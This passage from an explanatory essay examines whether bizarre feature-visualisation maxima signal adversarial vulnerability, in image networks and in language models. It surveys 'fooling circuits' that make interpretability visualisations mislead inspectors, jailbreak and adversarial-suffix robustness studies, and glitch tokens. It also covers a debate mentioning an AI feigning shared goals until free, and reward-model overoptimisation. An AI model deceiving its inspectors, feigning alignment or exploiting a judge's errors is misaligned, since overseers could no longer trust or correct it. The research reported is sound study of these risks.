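However, clearer pictures did not correspond to greater robustness. Under attack, VGG-16 did slightly better than the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet and slightly worse on Restricted ImageNet. The attack budget was so large that both networks failed almost completely, so a smaller one might reveal a difference.

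After adversarial training, ResNet-50 produced clearer pictures than VGG-16, even though it kept all its layers. Depth may affect how strange the pictures look, but it is at most one of several causes.

### Features that people cannot see

The best argument for the third premise is that strange pictures and vulnerability have a common cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but are too faint or intricate for people to notice. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its predictions, including these.

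They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is either 1 or −1, a feature is useful when

E[ y f(x) ] > 0,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

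Suppose each image consists of two numbers. The first has a mean of 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the two numbers vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, so its score is

x₁ + 40x₂.

The second feature is small, but it gets 40 times the weight because it is reliable. The last column shows the L2 change needed to move the average image of a class to the boundary.

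| Features used | Accuracy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 1 |
| Both | 98.7% | 0.125 |

Using the second feature makes the classifier more accurate but eight times easier to fool. Gradient ascent on this score also changes the second feature 40 times as fast as the first. If the second feature is a faint texture, the visualisation fills with that texture, which looks like noise to people. In this example, the strange visualisation and the vulnerability both come from the weight of 40 on the second feature.

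On this view, a regulariser can hide some of the features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on non-robust features.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested their proposal by training networks on data in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They built the data as follows:

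1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until a standard network labels it "cat".
3. Store the result under the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do the same for the rest of the training set.

They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. In one version they chose the new class at random for each image. In the other, they gave every image of a class the same new label, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats.

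| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that relied on visible features would have learned to call dogs cats and would have done worse than guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify real cats.

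The researchers also built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on this dataset produced fairly robust networks. So vulnerability depends partly on the data, and standard training doesn't always make a network vulnerable.

The altered images may contain some visible features of the new class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the labels were random. This explanation is less convincing for the fixed labels, because the visible features of the original class consistently point to the wrong answer.

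Not every adversarial example uses features of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that training on these examples does not produce a good classifier. The examples must therefore depend on quirks of the individual network rather than patterns in photographs. Superposition, the cause that Gorton and Lewis favour, could be one source of such quirks. But Nakkiran had to design his attack to avoid transfer, so ordinary attacks may rely more on features that networks share.

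Zhou and Firestone's participants could often guess the labels that networks gave to strange images, so it is also too simple to call these features non-human. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the features behind adversarial examples because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image.

These experiments support the idea that some strange visualisations and some attacks have a common cause. But Ilyas and colleagues did not measure how strange each network's visualisations were, so they did not test whether networks with stranger visualisations are more vulnerable.

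### Pictures that help people design an attack

A visualisation can reveal a weakness without looking strange. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used an image generator to make patches that cover a sixteenth of a photograph. They adjusted the generator's internal activations until a patch made ResNet-50 choose a particular wrong class. The same patch had to work on many photographs and in different positions.

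Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured balls. The researchers guessed that the balls caused the error and tested this by pasting a picture of a traffic light onto a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence.

This test matters because a real traffic light should have had no effect if the patches worked through some hidden pattern. A person understood the mistake well enough to cause it with an ordinary object. However, the researchers showed only the 6 most successful of 50 photographs for each attack of this kind, and they usually tried up to ten objects. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

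The patches also worked when printed. The researchers made 100 that did not look like their target class, printed the best ten and photographed each one beside nine household objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 31%. In separate digital tests, pasting in a shrunken photograph of the target class itself produced an average confidence of only 0.24%.

These attacks limit the area of the image that changes rather than the size of the change, so they do not produce adversarial examples in the sense used here. Their results still count against the third premise. Casper and colleagues compared seven ways of making patches, and the one that adjusted pixels directly, without a generator or any pressure to look realistic, was the least effective. Its patches were also stranger, with more high-frequency patterns and less coherent objects than those made with the generator.

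Ordinary feature visualisation was less useful for finding these faults. The researchers saw no evidence that it helped them find an object that would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. They think this is because the visualisations show what a class responds to in general, while their patches take the original photograph into account.

### A clear picture from an unchanged network

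Like the VITAL method, a different way of representing the image can make the pictures clearer while the network, and so its resistance to attack, stays the same. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, searched for images whose CLIP embeddings matched a written description. They wrote each image as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture up to 224 × 224 pixels:

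image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) ).

P_r is the layer with r × r pixels, and the tanh function keeps the final values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once.

A block of four pixels shows why this suppresses noise. Suppose the search has only two layers, one with a separate value for each pixel and one with a single value that all four pixels share. Suppose also that it omits the tanh function and takes a step of size 1 along the gradient.

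| Gradient at the four pixels | Change using separate values only | Change with the shared value added |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

In the first row, the four gradients add up to 4, so the shared value rises by 4, which raises every pixel. In the second row, they cancel out, so the shared value does not change. Broad patterns therefore grow faster than fine ones. As with the rescaled Fourier basis, the noisy maxima still exist, but the search is less likely to reach them first.

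Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise. Adding random shifts, pixel noise and two more CLIP models gave the image some structure, and then adding the layers at different resolutions gave a natural-looking picture. They also note that small, easily found changes to an image still fool OpenAI's CLIP models.

The evidence consists mainly of selected pictures, and some CLIP models gave poor results for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker suggest that a network's ability to generate images might indicate how robust it is. Their results make this doubtful for pictures made with their method, since CLIP can produce clear images but is still easy to fool.

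### Changing the picture at will

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed two ways to change a network's visualisations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost the same.

The first is a "fooling circuit", a small group of units added to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. With k a very large number, the circuit computes

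B = ReLU(D − kE),

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

A = B + C.

For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so the new unit A responds to feathers. During visualisation, C is zero and A equals D, so the search produces a doughnut. The circuit works because visualisations start from noise and look different from photographs at every step. The classifier told the two apart correctly 99.49% of the time. When the researchers used such circuits to change the visualisations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, they made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

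The second method needs no classifier. Visualisations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units with a threshold above the range that photographs reach. These units are inactive on photographs but determine what the visualisation shows. In one layer of ResNet-50, the researchers made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

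These manipulations show that visualisations need not reflect how a network processes photographs, but they don't show whether the network remains equally vulnerable. Geirhos and colleagues compared accuracy on ordinary images, not under attack. A fooling circuit might create a new weakness, because an attacker could alter a photograph so that the classifier E wrongly classifies it as a visualisation.

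Someone has to tamper with a network to insert these units, so the researchers also examined an unmodified GoogLeNet. They recorded which units in each layer responded to photographs of a class and which responded to the visualisation of that class. They measured the similarity s between two sets of responses by rank correlation, and then rescaled it:

(s_visualisation − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

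Here s_same compares two photographs of the same class, s_different compares photographs of different classes, and s_visualisation compares a photograph with the visualisation of its class. A result of 1 would mean that the network processes a visualisation of a cat much like a photograph of one, while 0 would mean that it processes them no more similarly than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane.

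The result was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualisation and the photograph lead to the same answer, but they mostly activate different units along the way. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

This result does not rule out a link with adversarial examples, which may also take unusual routes through the network. Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked images already differed from natural ones after the first block. Geirhos and colleagues compared visualisations only with photographs, so their test cannot show whether visualisations and attacked images activate the same units. They also tested only one network and one visualisation method. In their poster, they recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

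### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can learn very little about a function from its maximum without already knowing a lot about the function. They assume that someone knows which images give the highest and lowest activations, knows both values, and wants to predict the activation for another image. Guessing halfway between the two values is wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method based on this information can guarantee a smaller error.

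Even a linear function can defeat the prediction. Suppose an image has two pixels with values from 0 to 1, and compare

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Both f and g have a minimum of 0 when the pixels are black and a maximum of 1 when they are white, so their visualisations are identical. But for an image with only the first pixel white, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1.

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not show that visualisations are useless for the networks people train. Those networks' functions may be far more regular than the theorem assumes. For example, if a function's Lipschitz constant is known and small, it can be possible to predict whether some activations are nearer the maximum or the minimum.

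The theorem concerns predictions about activations, but a function of one variable shows that the same problem affects vulnerability. Suppose the input is a single number. A natural input at x = 0 is not a lion, one at x = 1 is, and the classifier answers "lion" when its score exceeds 0.5. Near these inputs, the score could have either of two shapes:

- **Gentle:** it rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1.
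- **Steep:** it rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.1, then slowly to 1 at x = 1.

In both cases the score falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Now add a distant peak,

p(x) = 5 max(0, 1 − |x − 20|),

which is zero everywhere except between x = 19 and x = 21.

| Shape near the data | Distant peak | Input with the highest score | Change that turns x = 0 into a "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | No | 1, a real lion | 0.5 |
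| Gentle | Yes | 20, unlike any natural input | 0.5 |
| Steep | No | 1, a real lion | 0.056 |
| Steep | Yes | 20, unlike any natural input | 0.056 |

The peak determines what the visualisation looks like, but how easy the attack is depends on the slope near x = 0. A sensible or strange peak can occur with a steep or shallow slope, so neither determines the other. A classifier with a sensible peak can be nine times as easy to fool as one with a bizarre peak.

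In the earlier example with the score x₁ + 40x₂, the strange visualisation and the vulnerability were linked because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Trained networks lie between that example and this one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are close to linear, and Engstrom and colleagues found that training near the data changed the visualisations far from it. Both give some reason to expect a link in practice, but its strength has to be measured.

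### How to test the claim about depth

A valid test of whether deeper networks are easier to fool would use the controlled comparison described earlier and measure the smallest change to each photograph that fools each network, which requires no visualisations.

To find out whether the pictures are informative, researchers would need a second measurement on the same networks. They could visualise every network with the same method, starting images and number of steps, then ask people who don't know which network made each picture to choose the picture's class from a list. The share of correct answers would measure how recognisable the pictures are.

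Researchers would then need to compare networks that had the same kind of training. Suppose people recognise 10% and 30% of the pictures from two networks with standard training, and 70% and 90% from two with adversarial training. If both standard networks have a robust accuracy of 1% and both adversarially trained ones have 40%, recognisability and robustness are strongly correlated across all four. But within each pair, the network with clearer pictures is no more robust than the other, so the pictures would show only which kind of training a network had.

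The third premise would gain support if, among networks with the same depth and training, those with stranger pictures were also easier to fool. Researchers should repeat the comparison with a second visualisation method, because the ranking of the networks by strangeness might change. If it did, a picture's strangeness would depend too much on the method to measure vulnerability.

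## Do the same findings hold for language models?

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and looks up an embedding for each one. The layers process these embeddings, and the last layer outputs a logit for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A language model is therefore a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, or 50,257 classes in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

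### Searching through words instead of pixels

Tokens can't be changed in small steps the way pixel brightness can. Each token's embedding is a point in a continuous space, but most points in that space don't correspond to any token. A search could adjust the embeddings freely and then replace each one with the nearest token's embedding, but this replacement can undo much of the gain. Trying every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

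The usual solution is to use the gradient to decide which substitutions to try. If a token with embedding e_a gives way to one with embedding e_b, the target f changes by roughly

(e_b − e_a) · ∇f,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding at that position. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is rarely a small change. The search therefore uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist, runs the model on some of the candidates and keeps those that work best.

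The perturbation budget is also different for text. It usually limits how many tokens the attacker may add or replace, but not how different they may be. Ten added tokens can be gibberish, so an attack within the budget may be obvious to a reader.

### Prompts that maximise an activation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used this kind of search to do for text what feature visualisation does for images. They chose a target inside Pythia-12B, an open language model, and looked for the 12-token prompt t that maximises

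f(t) − λH(t).

Here f is the activation and H, the regulariser, is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. The best λ varies by target, so the search keeps eight prompts at a time, each for a different λ. The resulting prompts range from fluent ones to those with the highest activation.

Researchers often report e^H, the perplexity. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely ones. For 12-token pieces of the Pile, Pythia's training text, H has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so a typical perplexity is about 40. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with H below 6, or perplexity below about 400, as within the range of natural text.

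The next table shows four prompts from a search for text that makes "grand" the next token. The second column is the logit of "grand" minus the highest logit of any other token. The last column shows how many standard deviations H is above its mean on the Pile.

| Prompt | Lead of "grand" | Perplexity | Distance from typical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds AFC, speaks during the | −0.88 | 57 | 0.3 |
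| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 3.48 | 115 | 1.0 |
| Building Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 4.50 | 411 | 2.1 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 4.87 | 1,481 | 3.3 |

The second prompt is an odd but readable snippet of a news story about a shop's grand opening, and it already makes "grand" about 32 times as likely as any other token. In a similar search for "dog", the prompt that most favoured "dog" over other tokens was a jumble of word fragments and punctuation, with a perplexity of 18,840. The search often repeated the target word, so the researchers had to reject prompts that contained it.

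The jumbled prompts bear on Nguyen and colleagues' idea that generative models might be harder to fool. A language model can compute the probability of a whole prompt, which an image classifier can't do for an image. But its prediction of the next token, like a classifier's label, does not reflect how unusual the input is. Pythia gave the jumble a tiny probability and still made "dog" about 100 times as likely as any other next token. A generative model therefore helps only if someone checks the prompt's probability separately.

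The search also revealed behaviour that natural text might not have shown. One unit in Pythia's tenth layer responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie example, if" activated it strongly. At a similar level of fluency, the best prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But many unrelated prompts also activated the unit at levels below 5, so the prompts that activate it most show only part of what it responds to. The search was also unreliable, with each run's highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different starting prompts.

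Thompson and colleagues also tested 50 random directions in the activations at each of seven layer positions. Without a limit on H, their search found prompts that produced higher activations than the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they considered only prompts with H below 6, the passages from the Pile did slightly better. For these directions, the search outperformed natural text only by using prompts unlike natural text, much as an unconstrained image search produces images unlike natural ones.

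### Tokens that cause erratic output

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes another prompt search modelled on feature visualisation. The search adjusts a prompt's embeddings to make a chosen continuation more likely, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

They made their best-known discovery by accident during this work, while checking whether tokens with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same strange tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

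Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and gave the ones it failed on to ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. They judged about 241 to be merely confusing, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and GPT-3 answered other requests with evasions, insults or remarks such as "You are a banana." Some answers changed between attempts, even at a setting that should always give the same output. By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT seemed to have been fixed.

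They suggested that these tokens hardly appeared in training. The vocabulary came from web text that seems to have included game logs, Reddit threads and the inner workings of online shops, while the training text was more carefully selected. A token could therefore enter the vocabulary without the model learning how to use it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they had no good argument for why such tokens would lie near the average embedding.

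These prompts are ordinary English requests except for one token, so they are much closer to natural text than the jumbled prompts for "dog". Image classifiers have no exact equivalent, because every possible pixel value appears many times in their training data. The explanation does not involve depth either. Rumbelow and Watkins found similar lists of tokens near the average embedding in the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, though they did not compare how erratically the two models behaved.

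### Are larger models harder to attack?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic study of how model size affects robustness, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained most of these models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the text. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look vulnerable.

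Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the Pythia models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they classified spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in a task that involved judging which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on two of four classification tasks.

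Size helped more consistently when Howe and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 models would still refuse harmful requests under attack. These models had already gone through safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from it.

Adversarial training made every model more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation than smaller ones to reach the same robustness. The training did not increase any advantage in robustness that larger models already had.

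Larger models were more robust when the attack changed. After training against adversarial strings placed at the end of a text, they kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. Models of every size failed when the string came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. The attacker gained when both sides doubled their computation, at every model size they studied. This advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

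### Mild changes and deliberate attacks in newer studies

Newer studies also give mixed results. Larger models tend to cope better with changes that aren't optimised to fool them. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three Llama 3.1 models on maths problems after small edits, such as spelling mistakes or a rewording with "not". The average score for lack of robustness across 11 kinds of edit fell from 10.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model, then rose to 5.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Negation was hard for all three, with scores of 17% to 22%.

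*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on unchanged text split into unusual tokens, so a familiar word might appear in unfamiliar pieces. Random splitting reduced performance on multilingual maths problems by 21% for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 16% for one with 14 billion, although the two performed almost identically with normal splitting. Across all the tasks, most of the improvement in robustness came between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

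Size is a poorer guide to resistance against deliberate attacks:

- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. The one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. Across seven models, larger ones tended to resist better, but the correlation of −0.64 was not statistically significant. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gave in twice as often as a Llama model with 3 billion.
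- *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the measured exploitability per unit of computation fell 19.7-fold for one jailbreak method but only 2.6-fold for another.

The last comparison could mislead, because running the largest model takes roughly 14 times as much computation as running the smallest. An attack can therefore become less effective per unit of computation even if larger models are no better at resisting each attempt.

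Adversarial training may make the effect of size more regular. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for relevant documents by comparing embeddings. Their robustness to attacks showed no clear trend with size before adversarial training, but improved smoothly with size afterwards. Xie and Yuille's image classifiers also kept improving with size under adversarial training, though they grew only in depth.

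### Has anyone separated depth from size?

None of the above studies of model size isolates the effect of depth, because larger language models usually have both more layers and wider ones. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers of width 128, and the largest has 36 layers of width 5,120.

Larger language models usually have more layers, but in the Qwen2.5 family the model with 3 billion parameters has 36 layers and the one with 7 billion has 28. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave both models a few labelled examples in the prompt and measured what share of the labels they could flip before accuracy fell below 70%. The share was 0.60 for the deeper model and 0.57 for the larger one. The researchers attribute the difference to depth, but it is only 0.03, and the models also differ in width. The paper also describes flipping at most half of the labels, which is hard to reconcile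 with values above 0.5. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the deeper of two models did worse, at 0.20 against 0.30. The researchers' theory covers only a one-layer model, so it can't establish whether depth helps.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, varied depth more directly. They first tested GPT-2 with true but misleading statements. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but it switches to "basketball" after enough repetitions of the statement that he is not good at basketball. The 12-layer version switched after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer version after 8 and the 36-layer version after 11. These versions also differ in width, so the researchers trained small models of the same kind with different numbers of layers but the same embedding size, 256. The deeper ones were again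 harder to mislead.

Their explanation treats each layer of a simplified transformer as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Suppose a model's prior knowledge contributes +2 to the score for the correct answer, and the prompt contains 40 copies of an example that should pull the score down by 1. The table compares one large step with ten steps, each a tenth as large.

| Layers | Step size | Pull from the examples | Final score |
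|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −4 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 1.01 |

The single step adds up all 40 copies and overshoots. With ten steps, each step adjusts for the correction already made, so further copies have less and less effect and the deeper model keeps the correct answer.

This advantage may not hold against a stronger attacker. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) let the attacker replace examples with arbitrary numbers instead of repeating true examples. They found that adding layers to small GPT-2-style models did not consistently make them more robust. They also proved that changing one example is enough to make a simplified one-layer transformer produce any number the attacker wants, so shallow transformers can be fooled, as shallow image classifiers can.

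In both experiments, deeper models also had more parameters. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) avoided this problem by comparing transformers with the same number of parameters, making the deeper ones narrower. It tested how well the models handled new combinations of familiar elements and found that most of the benefit of depth came from the first few layers. No one seems to have published the same comparison for attacks on language models.

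## Does a bizarre maximum mean that a learned concept is fragile?

Strange maxima also come up in a dispute about whether AI systems could learn human values. The dispute concerns how a learned concept behaves far from its training data, rather than how it responds to small changes in natural inputs. Both sides use faces as their example.

### Faces without noses

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that human value is fragile. If a powerful system ranked possible futures with a formula that covered everything people care about except boredom, it might fill the universe with one excellent moment, repeated forever.

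Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this example removes a whole component of value, so it is weak evidence about small errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But a network trained on photographs doesn't leave out noses. Grace showed eight computer-generated faces that she hadn't selected, and all looked ordinary, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. She thinks someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

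Grace concludes that a system's values need not match anyone's exactly to be acceptable, since people's values also differ from one another. She says the gap between the system's values and people's could be too large because a finite set of examples never completely determines a function, or because a system might pretend to share the intended goals until it was free to pursue its own. She thinks the gap could be very small if developers avoid the second problem.

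Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that a network can learn what a face is, but argued that the possible image it scores as most face-like doesn't look much like a human face.

Soares also doubted that anyone could make a system pursue a human concept, however well it had learned the concept. Several people commenting on the essay online made the same objection, saying that an advanced AI would understand human values but not care about them. Face generators can't settle that question because they have no goals.

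### Which image is the most face-like?

Grace's faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from photographs. The phrase "most face-like" could refer to at least three different images from such a system:

| Image | How to get it | Usual result |
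|---|---|---|
| A typical face | Give the generator random numbers | An ordinary face |
| The generator's central face | Set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value | An ordinary face |
| The highest-scoring face | Search for the image that a classifier or discriminator scores highest | Often unrecognisable after standard training |

One commenter posted the central face from StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, and it looked normal. But the most probable input need not produce the most probable image, because the generator can map many inputs to nearly the same picture, or a few inputs to very different ones. The central face is still a fair reply to the claim that the generator itself has learned a monstrous concept of a face. Other commenters, though, took Soares to mean the third image, and the first commenter asked why that one should matter when nobody uses a face generator that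 way.

Another commenter argued that diffusion models never look for the highest-scoring image, however much computation they use. A diffusion model can take guidance from a classifier, in which case it draws images roughly in proportion to

p(x) × p(face | x)^w,

where p(x) is the probability of the image among the training pictures and w is the weight on the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary photograph of a face a probability of 0.9 and a piece of nonsense 0.9999, but the photograph is 10¹² times as likely under p(x). With w = 1, the model is still about 900 billion times as likely to draw the photograph. More computation makes its samples follow this distribution more closely, which does nothing for the nonsense.

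Raising w makes the nonsense more likely relative to the photograph. At w = 100 the photograph is only 27 million times as likely as the nonsense, and at w = 300 the nonsense is about 52 times as likely as the photograph. The same commenter acknowledged this effect in diffusion models that produce plans, where a greater weight on the score gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

So the strange maximum can be harmless. It is like the distant peak at x = 20 in the earlier one-variable example, which a method that stays near natural inputs never reaches.

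Santurkar and colleagues got realistic pictures by maximising the class scores of an adversarially trained network. This result is also a partial answer to Soares's challenge, though the network often misclassified real photographs.

### When something searches for the judge's mistakes

The best answer to Grace's defenders is that many AI systems do search for high scores. A developer who wants an excellent essay can't just sample typical ones, so they might train a judge, a network that predicts how good people would find an essay, and then train a writer to score well with it. The writer is then rewarded for any essay that the judge overrates. The judge therefore has to be right about essays unlike any in its training data, which is much harder than producing typical essays.

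A GAN's generator also trains against a learned network, the discriminator, yet it produces ordinary faces, probably because the discriminator keeps learning. When the generator finds a strange image that passes for a photograph, the discriminator then trains on that image and learns to reject it. One commenter predicted that the faces would become weird if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, but had not tried it.

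The p(x) term in the formula above adds another protection by favouring familiar examples. One of Grace's critics objected that this trades quality for typicality. Little is lost with faces, because they are typical of photographs. But a plan that achieves something new may have to be unlike earlier plans, and a rule that favours familiar ones would then exclude it. A defender replied that a planning model could make new kinds of plan familiar by learning from its own attempts.

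Faces are also unusually easy to check. A person can spot a bad one at a glance, and a mistake produces only one bad picture. Both the judge and the person supervising it may miss a flaw in a plan, and a single failure could do serious harm. A one-in-a-million error rate is excellent for a face generator but might not be good enough for a system that makes irreversible decisions.

The two sides therefore disagree less about faces than about how people will use learned concepts. A bizarre maximum hardly matters if a system samples from what it has learned. But when a learned concept serves as a judge, and something searches hard for inputs that it scores highly, the judge's worst mistakes can matter more than its average accuracy.

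### How much searching is too much?

Selecting the answers that an imperfect judge scores highest can still improve quality. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead over the mean score comes from quality and half from error. Harder selection therefore still improves true quality, but only half as fast as the score rises. For quality to fall, errors must be worse among extreme answers than this model allows.

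Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller model and checked the results with the large one.

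One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small judge scores highest. They measured how far this moves the answers from the model's usual ones by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence. The improvement in the large judge's score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

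where α describes the early gain and β how quickly the judge's errors overtake it. The table works this out for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Improvement in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The small judge's score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would not notice the decline. With reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the score, the curve had a different shape but also rose and then fell.

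Larger judges allowed more improvement before the decline, and α and β changed smoothly with the judge's size. More training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the judge's errors any more than a smaller one did. These results concern disagreement between two networks, so the figures might differ with human judges. They also don't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size.

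Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that using several judges at once reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because the judges share some of their errors. The problem also remains without a separate judge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines when they trained language models directly on preferences between answers.

Size protected the reward models described earlier less reliably against deliberate attacks. That doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared reward models trained on the same preferences and did not attack them word by word.

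### Can training remove the mistakes?

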